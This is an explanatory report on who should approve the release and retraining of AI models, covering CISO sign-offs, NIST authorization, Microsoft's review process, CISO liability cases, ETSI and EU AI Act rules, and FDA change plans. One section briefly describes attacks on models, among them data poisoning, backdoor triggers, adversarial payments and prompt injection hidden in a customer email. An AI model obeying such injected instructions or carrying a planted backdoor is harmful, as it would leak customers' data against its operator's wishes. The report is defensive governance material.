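# Security sign-off for AI models at deployment and retraining, and the role of the chief information security officer

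## What a security sign-off is and why retraining complicates it

A security sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which a release must have before it can go ahead. Software companies and government agencies have relied on sign-offs since at least the mid-2000s. Some organisations now require one before an AI model goes live and another before a retrained version replaces it. The signer is often the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's information and systems.

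Approving releases is a small part of a CISO's job. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, asks organisations to appoint such an officer to build and run an organisation-wide security programme; Tenable's *Senior Information Security Officer* reproduces the wording. Federal agencies call the role senior agency information security officer, and NIST's *CISO* glossary entry treats the two titles as equivalent. NIST's *SAISO* entry adds that the officer is the chief information officer's main link to the officials who authorise systems. The CISO of a federal agency therefore typically advises the person who signs. In a company, the CISO may sign, though the power to refuse a release varies between organisations.

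A sign-off has force only at a gate, a point in the release process that a model passes only when it meets set conditions. If a CISO advises a product team that its new model leaks customer records, the team can still ship it. If an auditor finds the leak four months after release, the audit may force a repair, but the records have been leaking all that time. With a gate, the model stays out of service until somebody signs, so the people who want the release have to produce the evidence. A gate also takes time at every release, which is bearable for a product that ships every other year but much less so for a model that changes weekly.

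### The two practices it descends from

Microsoft launched its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) in 2004. The SDL set security requirements for each phase of software development and ended with a Final Security Review. According to Microsoft's later history of the SDL, products at the time came out every two to three years, and one long inspection near the end suited that schedule.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter of its SDL guidance as of 2012, describes the steps. The product team schedules the review for four to six weeks before release and submits the required information by a fixed date. The review cannot start until the team has finished the earlier milestones, including a review of its threat models, which are written accounts of who might attack the product and how. A security advisor then checks that the threat models are complete and current. The advisor also compares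 the security bugs that the team deferred or rejected with a severity standard called the bug bar, and validates the output of the security tools, sometimes asking for additional tools. If the team cannot meet a requirement, it applies for an exception, which the advisor may grant if the overall risk is tolerable. The review takes from a few days to six weeks.

If the team has corrected every issue, the product passes and the advisor certifies that it meets the SDL's requirements. If issues remain, the product can pass with exceptions, provided the advisor and the team agree on a compromise and the team logs the exceptions for correction in the next release. If they cannot agree, the advisor cannot approve the product and it cannot ship. The team must then fix what it can or escalate. To escalate, the two sides write a joint report on the risk and the business reason for taking it, which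 typically goes to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy. A team that skips the procedure fails immediately. Microsoft's examples include shipping without the sign-off and claiming that the SDL does not apply when the evidence shows that it does.

The advisor's refusal therefore holds only until someone more senior overrules it. The standard for passing is also somewhat flexible. Microsoft bars any release with a known vulnerability, even a low-severity one, yet has teams log the security issues they leave for the next release. These two instructions are hard to reconcile.

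The US government's counterpart is the authorization to operate, which rests on one person's acceptance of risk. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the system's owner first assembles a package for a senior executive called the authorizing official. The package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on the safeguards, an executive summary, and a list of known deficiencies with the planned repairs. The authorizing official determines the risk with the agency's security officer, then decides whether to accept it or have the owner reduce it. Either way, some risk remains after safeguards are in place, which is called residual risk. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to proceed despite a known residual risk, made by someone with the authority to do so. The authorizing official may delegate almost all of the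 work to a representative, but not that decision or the signature on it.

The signed decision sets terms and conditions and, usually, an expiration date for the authorization. The official may also allow a short run with few users so the owner can test a system before every safeguard is ready. If the official refuses authorization, a new system does not go live, and a system already running must stop all activity. The official can also withdraw an authorization later, for example if the owner fails to keep up the agreed monitoring. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the authorizing official is the chief information officer.

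Microsoft's advisor certifies that a product meets a list of requirements. An authorizing official may approve a system that falls short, after weighing the shortfall against what the agency needs the system to do, and is accountable for the result. NIST expects this official to control the system's budget or run the operation that depends on it. A CISO's signature on an AI model could mean that the model meets the requirements or that the CISO accepts its shortcomings, and the record should make clear which.

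### Behaviour that comes from data

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them, but a machine-learning model gets its rules from data. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers on example data come close to the right ones. The weights then determine how the model responds to new inputs. Retraining means changing the weights with new data. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower data for a particular task. A language model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's designer places before the user's input. Editing the prompt can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

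This report uses two invented examples from here on. The first is a bank that uses a fraud-detection model to score every card payment. Thieves change their habits, so the bank retrains the model every week on the latest transactions. The training program that runs this Monday is identical to last Monday's, so a code review would find no changes. But the weights are new, and the model will now flag some payments it would have allowed last week.

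The other example is a shop's customer-support assistant, which answers questions about orders. The shop built it on a language model supplied by a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The shop wrote the system prompt and connected the assistant to its order records, but it did not train the model and has no access to the weights. When the supplier replaces the model, the assistant may behave differently even though the shop has changed nothing.

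*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's guidance for AI developers (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), attributes part of the difficulty to a blurred boundary between code and data. Engineers have well-tried methods for recording versions of source code and rebuilding a release exactly, and these methods cover the program that defines a model. But the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and the data collection and processing behind them are hard to record in full. Some models are also too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. A reviewer who opens the fraud model's file sees a large set of numbers and cannot identify any one of them as the rule for foreign card payments.

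The evidence for a sign-off therefore has to come from tests of how the model behaves and from its provenance, the record of where the model, its data and its code came from and who changed them. Both need to refer to a particular model artefact, meaning the exact files that go into service: weights, configuration, and any code and prompts that ship with them. Neither proves that the model is secure. Cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are no such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice.

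Help Net Security's *A CISO's guide to securing AI models* describes models as dynamic, with behaviour that can change as they learn from new data. That description is loose for these two systems, since neither learns while it serves customers. The fraud model changes when the bank swaps in new weights, and the assistant changes when someone edits the prompt or the supplier updates the model. Each of these changes could trigger a new sign-off, provided the bank or the shop hears of it. An approval can also go out of date while the files stay the same, because the world has changed. Help Net Security lists this as drift, the decline of a live model's performance over time.

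### The attacks a reviewer has in mind

Retraining also gives attackers new opportunities. Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks into those made during training and those made after deployment, and the bank is exposed to the first kind every week when it retrains. According to *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning operations add continuous training to the ordinary software release process.

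Data poisoning means planting data in a training set to change what the model learns. For example, a fraud ring might make hundreds of small, unusual payments through accounts it owns and dispute none of them, so that next week's model learns to treat the pattern as legitimate. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker, such as a merchant name that makes the fraud model approve any payment.

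Other attacks target the finished model. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, as when a thief adjusts the amount and timing of a payment until the model scores it as normal. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. For example, a customer's email might contain a hidden instruction to disclose someone else's address. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. A thief could use this to practise on a private copy of the fraud model.

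### The path of one release

Details differ between organisations, but a release that needs a sign-off goes through roughly these steps:

1. Change proposed. The bank's model team asks to replace last week's fraud model, or the shop asks to move its assistant to the supplier's newer model.
2. Evidence gathered. The team identifies the model artefact and collects its provenance, a description of what changed, and the problems still open from last time.
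3. Tests run. Testers attack the candidate and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim.
4. Decision signed. The named person approves, approves with conditions or refuses, and records any risk acceptance.
5. Release watched. The new version goes to a few users first; Microsoft begins with its own development team and widens the circle in stages it calls rings. If something goes wrong, the operator performs a rollback, returning the live service to an earlier approved version.

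The bank has seven days for all of this. The longest Final Security Review takes six weeks, by which time about six newer models would be waiting for review. Microsoft faced the same problem when its services began to ship daily or several times a day. It now measures security continuously during development and puts new features and material changes through a final review before release. A security manager and a privacy manager both verify each task in that review, according to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*.

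NIST's solution is called ongoing authorization. After the system has gone through one complete review from scratch, the authorizing official can drop the authorization's expiry date and rely on continuous monitoring. The official reviews the results on a set schedule, and immediately if a predefined event occurs, and still has to acknowledge the risk each time. NIST warns that this is impractical unless automated tools do a substantial part of the monitoring.

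Both solutions need someone to decide which changes are too small for a fresh review, which is harder for model weights than for code. A reviewer can read the changes between two versions of a program, but when a fraud model is retrained each week, almost every weight may change slightly, and a list of those changes would not show which payments the new model treats differently. One response is a pre-approved change plan, an agreement on which model updates may ship without a new full review and what tests they must pass.

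NIST is still adapting its general security controls to these cases. In January 2026 it circulated *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline on using and fine-tuning predictive AI, the category that includes the fraud model. NIST has since renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September 2026 executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

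The shop lacks evidence more than time, since the supplier holds most of what a reviewer would want to see. A rough precedent in federal practice is the authorization to use, in which one agency relies on the package that another assembled for a shared system. The customer agency reads the package, considers how old the results are and whether its own setting differs, and may ask for more information or further safeguards. If the provider won't supply the safeguards, the customer can add its own. The customer agency then signs its own acceptance of the risk and remains accountable for what happens to its operations. The provider must notify the customer of significant changes. A shop that rents a language model gets such notice only if its contract requires it.

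## Who signs, and with what authority

Who signs matters most when people disagree about a release. Suppose the bank's testers take 200 fraudulent payments, disguise them by changing the amounts and timing, and run them through both the new version of the fraud model and the one in service. The new version lets 60 through, an attack success rate of 30%, while the current one lets through 20. The CISO objects to the release, but the head of card payments wants it because the new version catches a gift-card scam that the current one misses and that costs the bank $40,000 a day.

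Both are trying to stop fraud. Refusing to sign off on a retrained model leaves the old one running, so a refusal also has a security downside.

### Four ways to settle the dispute

The bank could give the CISO a veto. The new version then stays out of service until the model team repairs it or the bank adds a safeguard that satisfies the CISO, such as a manual check on payments that resemble the disguised ones. If the head of card payments won't wait, they can only appeal to someone more senior, as at Microsoft.

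The strength of a veto depends on who hears the appeal. According to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), 64% of CISOs report into IT, typically to the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer (CTO), and only 11% report to the chief executive. The figures come from a survey by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the recruiter Artico Search. SecurityBrief UK's *Executive-level CISO titles surge amid rising scope strain* (2026) puts the sample at 662 CISOs. If the CISO and the team that builds the fraud model both report to the CIO, a veto blocks a project of the CISO's own manager, who may then hear the appeal.

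Alternatively, the CISO advises and a business owner accepts the risk, much as an authorizing official does in a federal agency. The CISO records the objection, the head of card payments signs a risk acceptance, and the new version can go live the same day. The consultancy Deloitte recommends a similar arrangement, in which every significant AI use has a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, and a map of decision rights specifies who can approve deployment and who can pause or restrict the system. The CISO helps define the security controls and escalation rules "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". Since approving and pausing are separate rights, the bank could let the head of card payments approve the model and let the CISO pause it if thieves start to exploit the weakness.

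This works well for the dispute over disguised payments, because the head of card payments answers for fraud losses of both kinds. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else. If the weakness exposed customers' transaction records, customers would suffer most of the harm, while the card payments department would keep its savings on the gift-card scam.

A committee could decide instead. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) reports that half of organisations have a dedicated AI governance committee. The bank's might include security, legal, data and payments. If approval must be unanimous, any member, including the CISO, can block a model. If a majority is enough, the head of card payments can get a model approved over the CISO's objection by persuading a few colleagues. The main reason to involve lawyers and data specialists is that they may notice a problem neither side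 has raised. But a committee that meets monthly would see only about one in four of the bank's weekly models, so it could only set the rules for routine releases and hear disputes.

Committees also make it unclear who is responsible. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* describes companies where AI risk belongs to everyone, "which means no one", and advises boards to ask what happens when security, legal and the business disagree. A committee's decision counts as a sign-off only if one person, presumably the chair, signs it.

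The last option is for a separate officer for AI or model risk to sign, with security as one of several reviewers. This officer weighs the CISO's objection alongside reports on the model's accuracy, its treatment of customers and its legal position. They may know enough about machine learning to ask whether a real thief could produce the disguised payments, or whether the testers relied on information that only the bank has. They could approve the new version with the manual check as a condition. The risk is that security's objection becomes one item on a long list. The officer's other duties also affect how much they want a release. A model-risk officer is employed to find faults in models and has little to gain from one, but a chief AI officer responsible for spreading AI through the bank has almost as much interest in it as the head of card payments.

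### Should it be the CISO?

The main argument for having the CISO sign is independence. The product team wants its model in service, and a signatory from that team would be judging the team's own work. CISOs also run many of the controls that a release depends on. In *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, Gu, the China CISO of the consumer health company Haleon, lists access management, logging, monitoring and incident response among them. Gu wants each AI use to meet technical criteria on such matters before it goes live. For example, whether a hidden instruction in an email can make the shop's assistant reveal another customer's address depends partly on which order records the assistant can open, and the CISO's team may well set that limit.

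Opponents can dispute both points. Most CISOs report into IT, so many are independent of the product team but not of the executive above that team. Incident response is also less concentrated than Gu's list implies. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) draws on a survey by Fastly, the internet infrastructure company where Erwin is CISO. IT operations teams help manage incidents at 69% of the organisations surveyed, and cybersecurity teams at 64%. For some attacks, including account takeovers, engineers may do the actual repair.

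Expertise is a harder problem. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of CISOs have a dedicated AI policy, but 71% have not tested their AI systems. A CISO who has never commissioned such a test will struggle to judge whether a 30% attack success rate is alarming. The SecMLOps framework, which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, divides secure machine learning among eight roles, none of them a CISO: a business stakeholder, a solution architect, a data scientist, a data engineer, a software engineer, a DevOps engineer (who automates software releases), an MLOps engineer (who does the same for models) and a SecMLOps engineer. The SecMLOps engineer is the closest to a CISO, and carries out security assessments, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents. The framework makes adversarial testing mandatory before deployment, but none of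 the role descriptions includes approving or refusing a release.

A CISO can sign off on a model without fully understanding it, but only if somebody independent can advise on it. Signatories seldom understand everything they sign for. A federal authorizing official relies on assessors, and a CISO can approve an encryption system without being able to design one. But if the only people at a bank who can interpret the test results are those who trained the model, the CISO's independence is a formality. Large companies are starting to fill this gap. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) reports that 65% of companies with revenue of at least $10 billion now have a head of AI security, though most of these people also hold another leadership job.

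The CISO also has little control over data teams. Suppose the new fraud model lets disguised payments through because the data team labelled disputed payments badly. The CISO can't order the team to relabel them and can only refuse the model. That gives the CISO strong leverage over a new product, since the team has nothing in service until it complies. The leverage is weaker when the model is a retrained one, because the team still has a working old version. Meanwhile, the gift-card losses grow every day until somebody overrules the CISO.

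Erwin reports that 73% of organisations in Fastly's survey hold the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach, yet the people, budgets and systems that could prevent one are often outside the CISO's control. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI. A defender of the CISO's signature could argue that a CISO who will take the blame anyway should at least be able to stop the release. Moving the signature to another technology executive might not help, because IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of CIOs and CTOs answer for AI systems they do not fully control. CIO.com's *CIOs are being held accountable for AI they don't fully control* (2026) gives the sample as 2,000 technology executives.

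However, a veto supplies only part of the missing power, because the CISO can use it to stop the fraud model but not to pay for a better one. Erwin wants boards to ask whether the organisation gave the CISO the means to fix a known risk, and who accepted that risk if the fix had to wait. Security Today (2026) offers loosely related evidence from a survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Among CISOs who were optimistic about AI risk, 74% had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of pessimists, and 81% owned the AI security budget, compared with 50% of pessimists. These figures relate to optimism rather than security, and good management may explain both the clear ownership and the optimism.

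For the fraud model, these arguments favour dividing the authority between the head of card payments and the CISO. The head of card payments is better able to weigh one kind of fraud against another, and has the budget to act on that judgement. The CISO is better placed to set the security tests and to pause the model when an attack begins. A weakness that could expose customers' data should need more than the business owner's acceptance, because they would not bear most of the harm.

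### Who owns AI risk in practice

Survey results vary widely with the question asked. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports one of the more useful surveys, published by IANS and Artico Search in October 2026. In it, 514 CISOs said which executive holds primary accountability for AI governance, with results separated by company size. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, covers a wider group, whose members work in auditing, governance, privacy and technology as well as security. *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* comes from Splunk, which sells monitoring and security software.

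| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | CISO's share | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, revenue under $1 billion (Hinton) | 249 CISOs | Primary accountability for AI governance | 26% | CISO, 26% |
| IANS and Artico, $1 billion to $10 billion (Hinton) | 192 CISOs | Primary accountability for AI governance | 11% | CIO, 38% |
| IANS and Artico, $10 billion or more (Hinton) | 73 CISOs | Primary accountability for AI governance | 7% | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% |
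| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals | Ultimate responsibility for AI | 13% | Board or executives, 28% |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs | Whether the CISO is responsible for AI governance and risk management | 96% | Yes, 96% |

Splunk's 96% and the 7% at the largest companies are compatible, because almost every CISO has some responsibility for AI risk but very few at large companies have the main responsibility. Splunk wants CISOs to buy its products, so it has reason to prefer the 96% figure. The 7% figure comes from a small sample of 73 and represents about five people. The chief AI officer's lead over the CIO at these companies, 22% to 18%, is about three respondents. The fall in the CISO's share from small companies to large ones is more convincing, because it appears at each step up in company size.

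Hinton reports that 15% to 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable; Coker gives the range as 14% to 19%. In ISACA's poll, 20% of respondents didn't know where ultimate responsibility would lie, and 56% didn't know how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. The second figure may be more worrying for sign-off, since an approval that allows for a rollback assumes that somebody can carry one out.

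A survey by the AI security vendor Acuvity asked who leads AI security. Security Magazine reports that the CIO came first with 29% and the CISO fourth with 14.5%, behind chief data officers and infrastructure teams. Some large organisations have no CISO. Deloitte surveyed senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 49% reported having the role, up from 31% in 2023.

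These figures don't show who can stop a release. A company may make its CIO accountable for AI governance and still give its CISO a veto over anything that touches customer data. An appeal to the board may not reach anyone who specialises in the subject. Hinton reports that 21% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, compared with 9% of smaller companies.

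### What a CISO answers for personally

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, is one of the clearer statements of a CISO's legal duties. It applies to companies that hold a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) defines the CISO as the qualified person who oversees and implements the company's cybersecurity programme and enforces its policy. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year, including on material risks and plans to fix serious shortcomings, and must promptly report significant incidents.

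The rule also gives the CISO formal authority to approve some safeguards. If the company can't encrypt stored data, for example, the CISO may approve an alternative safeguard in writing and must review it at least annually. Similar provisions cover multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity when someone logs in, and, at the largest companies, tools that detect intruders. The rule does not give the CISO a veto over releases, but it does require the company to update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially changes its cyber risk. A new fraud model could be such a change.

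By 15 April each year, the company must file either a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must list the sections the company failed to meet and either give a timetable for fixing the failures or confirm that they have been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO both sign. JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again* describes the two signatures as part of a drive to make senior officers more accountable. The company must keep the supporting records for five years, including records of the systems it identified as needing material improvement. According to the compliance vendor ComplianceForge, the last requirements of the amended rule took effect on 1 November 2025.

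A CISO in New York can be overruled on a release and still have to sign the compliance filing that covers it. For example, if the head of card payments overrules the CISO in March and the release turns out to breach the rule, the CISO still signs the following April's filing. The CISO can do so honestly by signing an acknowledgment of noncompliance, provided the chief executive signs it too.

Two American cases have done more than the New York rule to make security chiefs worry about personal liability. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, after attackers had compromised the company's Orion software in an operation known as Sunburst. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*,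 the SEC accused both of fraud for lying about the company's security practices and risks, and had never before sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident.

According to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025), the court dismissed most of the allegations in July 2024 but let a narrow fraud claim over certain security disclosures proceed against Brown. The SEC dropped the rest of the case "with prejudice" on 20 November 2025, so it cannot bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that the decision was an exercise of its discretion and does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court ruled in Brown's favor on the remaining claim, so the outcome sets no precedent that would protect another CISO facing a similar one.

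In 2016, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers. Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer, tried to hide the breach from the Federal Trade Commission. A jury convicted him of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime that one knows about. He received three years' probation in 2023 (Dissent, 2025, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*).

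MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025) reports that Sullivan's lawyers argued the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a cybersecurity incident. The federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, and in November it refused a rehearing and issued an amended opinion by Judge McKeown (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's petition, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June, so the conviction stands.

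The SEC accused Brown of misleading investors, and the jury convicted Sullivan of concealment. Neither case was about approving a release. A CISO who approves a fraud model with a known weakness, and records that weakness accurately, has done something quite different. The cases are therefore poor evidence that signing is itself legally dangerous, though they may still affect how CISOs behave.

### How fear of liability distorts a sign-off

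One likely effect is too many refusals. Suppose the bank estimates that the new fraud model adds a 2% chance that a fraud ring will find its weakness before next week's retraining and steal $5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000. Keeping the old model for another week would cost $40,000 a day in gift-card fraud, or $280,000 in total, so on these figures the bank should release the new model.

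The CISO has different incentives. The CISO will get no credit for saving $280,000, but will have signed the approval if the ring succeeds. A CISO who fears dismissal or a lawsuit may therefore refuse to sign, which would cost the bank $180,000 on average. The head of card payments can be biased toward approving when the savings appear in their own results and the losses in somebody else's.

The other likely effect is that CISOs will write less down. A written account of a weakness helps the people who must fix it, but it can also help a regulator or a plaintiff prove that the signatory knew about it. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting vulnerabilities. A nervous CISO might raise the disguised payments by phone,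 describe them vaguely in the file, or avoid commissioning the test. If the model changes every week, the damage builds up quickly, because next Monday's reviewer won't know which weakness to test again.

Erwin reports that 94% of organisations in Fastly's survey have changed their policies in response to CISO liability. Some have clarified the role or involved the board more closely, while others have focused on legal support and disclosure procedures. Erwin objects to relying on the legal measures because they "do not patch systems". Those measures could still make a CISO more willing to write down a weakness, which is a step towards fixing it.

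A thin record is also a poor legal defence. The New York rule requires companies to keep evidence of the problems they identify, and Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach. A CISO who records the 30% attack success rate, and has the head of card payments sign separately for the decision to accept it, is better protected than one who leaves the figure out.

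## Which deployments and retrainings need a new review

A model's first release needs a review, but it is harder to decide which later changes need another. The bank's fraud model changes every Monday, and the shop's assistant changes whenever somebody edits its prompt. Reviewers could never keep up with a complete review of every change, but without any further reviews, an approval from last spring would cover a model that nobody in security has tested.

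### What the European standard makes compulsory

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, comes closest to a general answer. The standard, numbered EN 304 223, contains 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. To comply, a company must meet the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An accompanying guide applies the standard to particular cases, including a company's customer chatbot and a mid-size firm's fraud detection system, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

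An organization's duties depend on its role. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator puts it to use and maintains it. The bank is both, and so is the shop, which operates its assistant and counts as a developer because it built the assistant around someone else's model.

| Event | What ETSI asks for | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model or system | Testing as part of a security assessment | shall |
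| An operator is about to deploy a system | The operator's own tests, with the developer's help | shall |
| A company plans to use a model that someone else has released | Running the evaluations again | shall |
| A developer revises a model through user feedback or continuous learning | Repeating the checks on data and inputs | shall |
| Someone adds or changes a setting | Threat modelling for the new risks | shall |
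| A developer makes a major update | Treating it as a new model, with new security tests | should |
| Someone edits a system prompt | An entry in an audit log | should |
| A developer changes a model that others rely on | Helping operators to evaluate the change | should |

The data checks look compulsory for the bank's Monday retraining, because the new version learns from last week's payments and from customers' disputes, which is a revision through feedback on most readings. It is less clear whether the bank must also test the finished model. The more natural of two readings is that a small update doesn't count as a new model, and that new tests are only advisable even after a large one. Taken literally, the first row of the table covers every model that a developer releases, including Monday's, but that would make the recommendation about major updates redundant, since every update would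 already need the tests.

The standard contains no definition of "major". A bank could therefore comply while deciding that none of its 52 retrainings a year is major.

The compulsory data checks are a weaker security safeguard than a test of the finished model. They can find malformed records, duplicates and files from an unknown source, but they would probably miss payments that a fraud ring deliberately left undisputed, because every record is genuine. A test of the model has a better chance of detecting this manipulation if the tester thinks to try similar payments.

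The standard also does not mention a CISO, set a pass mark for the tests or require anyone to approve the result. An organisation that wants a sign-off has to choose the approver and set the pass mark itself.

### Where the wording came from, and what NIST adds

ETSI based the standard partly on *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in November 2023. The guidelines advise developers to treat major updates like new versions, because a change to data, models or prompts can change how the system behaves. They don't define "major" either. They also advise developers to release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. ETSI made the advice on releases a requirement but kept the advice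 on updates as a recommendation.

NIST's guidance for AI developers is stricter about retraining. Booth and colleagues advise developers to retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a data source, with no exemption for small updates. But this guidance is also voluntary, and it leaves the choice of tests to each organisation's policy.

Federal agencies have firmer rules in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that NIST's draft AI overlays adapt. Under its provisions on configuration changes, an agency decides which types of change need control, analyses the security effects of a proposed change before making it, and records the decision to approve or reject it. This is closer to a sign-off than anything in the ETSI standard, but the agency still decides whether weekly retraining is a type of change that needs control. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in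 December 2025, organises advice on AI under the goals of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. It is more useful for planning a security programme than for deciding whether a particular retrained model needs a new review.

### The EU AI Act's test of a substantial modification

The EU AI Act gives the same distinction legal consequences, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or banks use to assess credit. Article 15 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The cybersecurity requirement specifically covers data poisoning and adversarial examples. A retrained version has to meet these requirements too.

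Before a high-risk system goes into service, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out this check itself. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn in service, changes to it don't count as substantial when the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

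Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may call for a new assessment. A system whose intended purpose changes also counts as a new system. The recital describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a system that adjusts itself while in use better than one whose staff train a new version offline and then deploy it.

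The difference may not matter much in practice. The Act defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the purpose. A bank that retrains its credit-scoring model weekly would need to have planned and documented the retraining to rely on either this definition or the exception for continued learning. If it had, it could probably rely on the definition even if the exception did not apply.

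No company has to follow Article 43(4) yet. The high-risk obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered from December 2027. The Act's credit scoring category explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's fraud model would not be high-risk on that ground. An assistant that answers questions about orders would normally not be high-risk either. Article 43(4) is therefore not a duty for these two systems, but it is a useful pattern to copy.

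### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with repeated updates earlier than most. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally has to apply to the agency again, which is impractical for software that improves with each new batch of data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

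Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It expects to retrain the model on images from scanners that were not in its original data. Its plan would have three parts:

1. A description of modifications, which identifies the changes the company intends to make. Here that would be retraining on images from additional scanners, with the same purpose and the same kind of patient.
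2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the company will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The protocol includes the results that a new version has to achieve.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and in combination.

If the retrained model achieves those results, the company documents them and ships it. If the model falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the model to detect tumours as well, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't cover that. Changing the plan itself, such as by lowering the pass mark after a model fails, generally needs the FDA's approval too.

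This is the most developed form of the pre-approved change plan. Its main advantage is that the two sides argue about what is good enough before anyone has a finished model and a launch date. In the bank's dispute over disguised payments, the head of card payments was already losing money to the gift-card scam when the CISO objected. If the two had agreed on a limit for the attack success rate in January, they would at least have known which of them was asking for an exception.

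The FDA can be strict because it is an outside authority with legal powers. A company's internal plan has no such backing, and a senior executive can usually amend it quickly.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks were revalidating models long before the current interest in AI. In April 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models of every kind, from credit scores to derivatives pricing. The agencies advised banks to validate material changes to a model and to review every model at least once a year (OCC, 2011). They said validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. Validators should also have explicit authority to challenge the developers, and banks should reject a model if its faults are too severe to fix.

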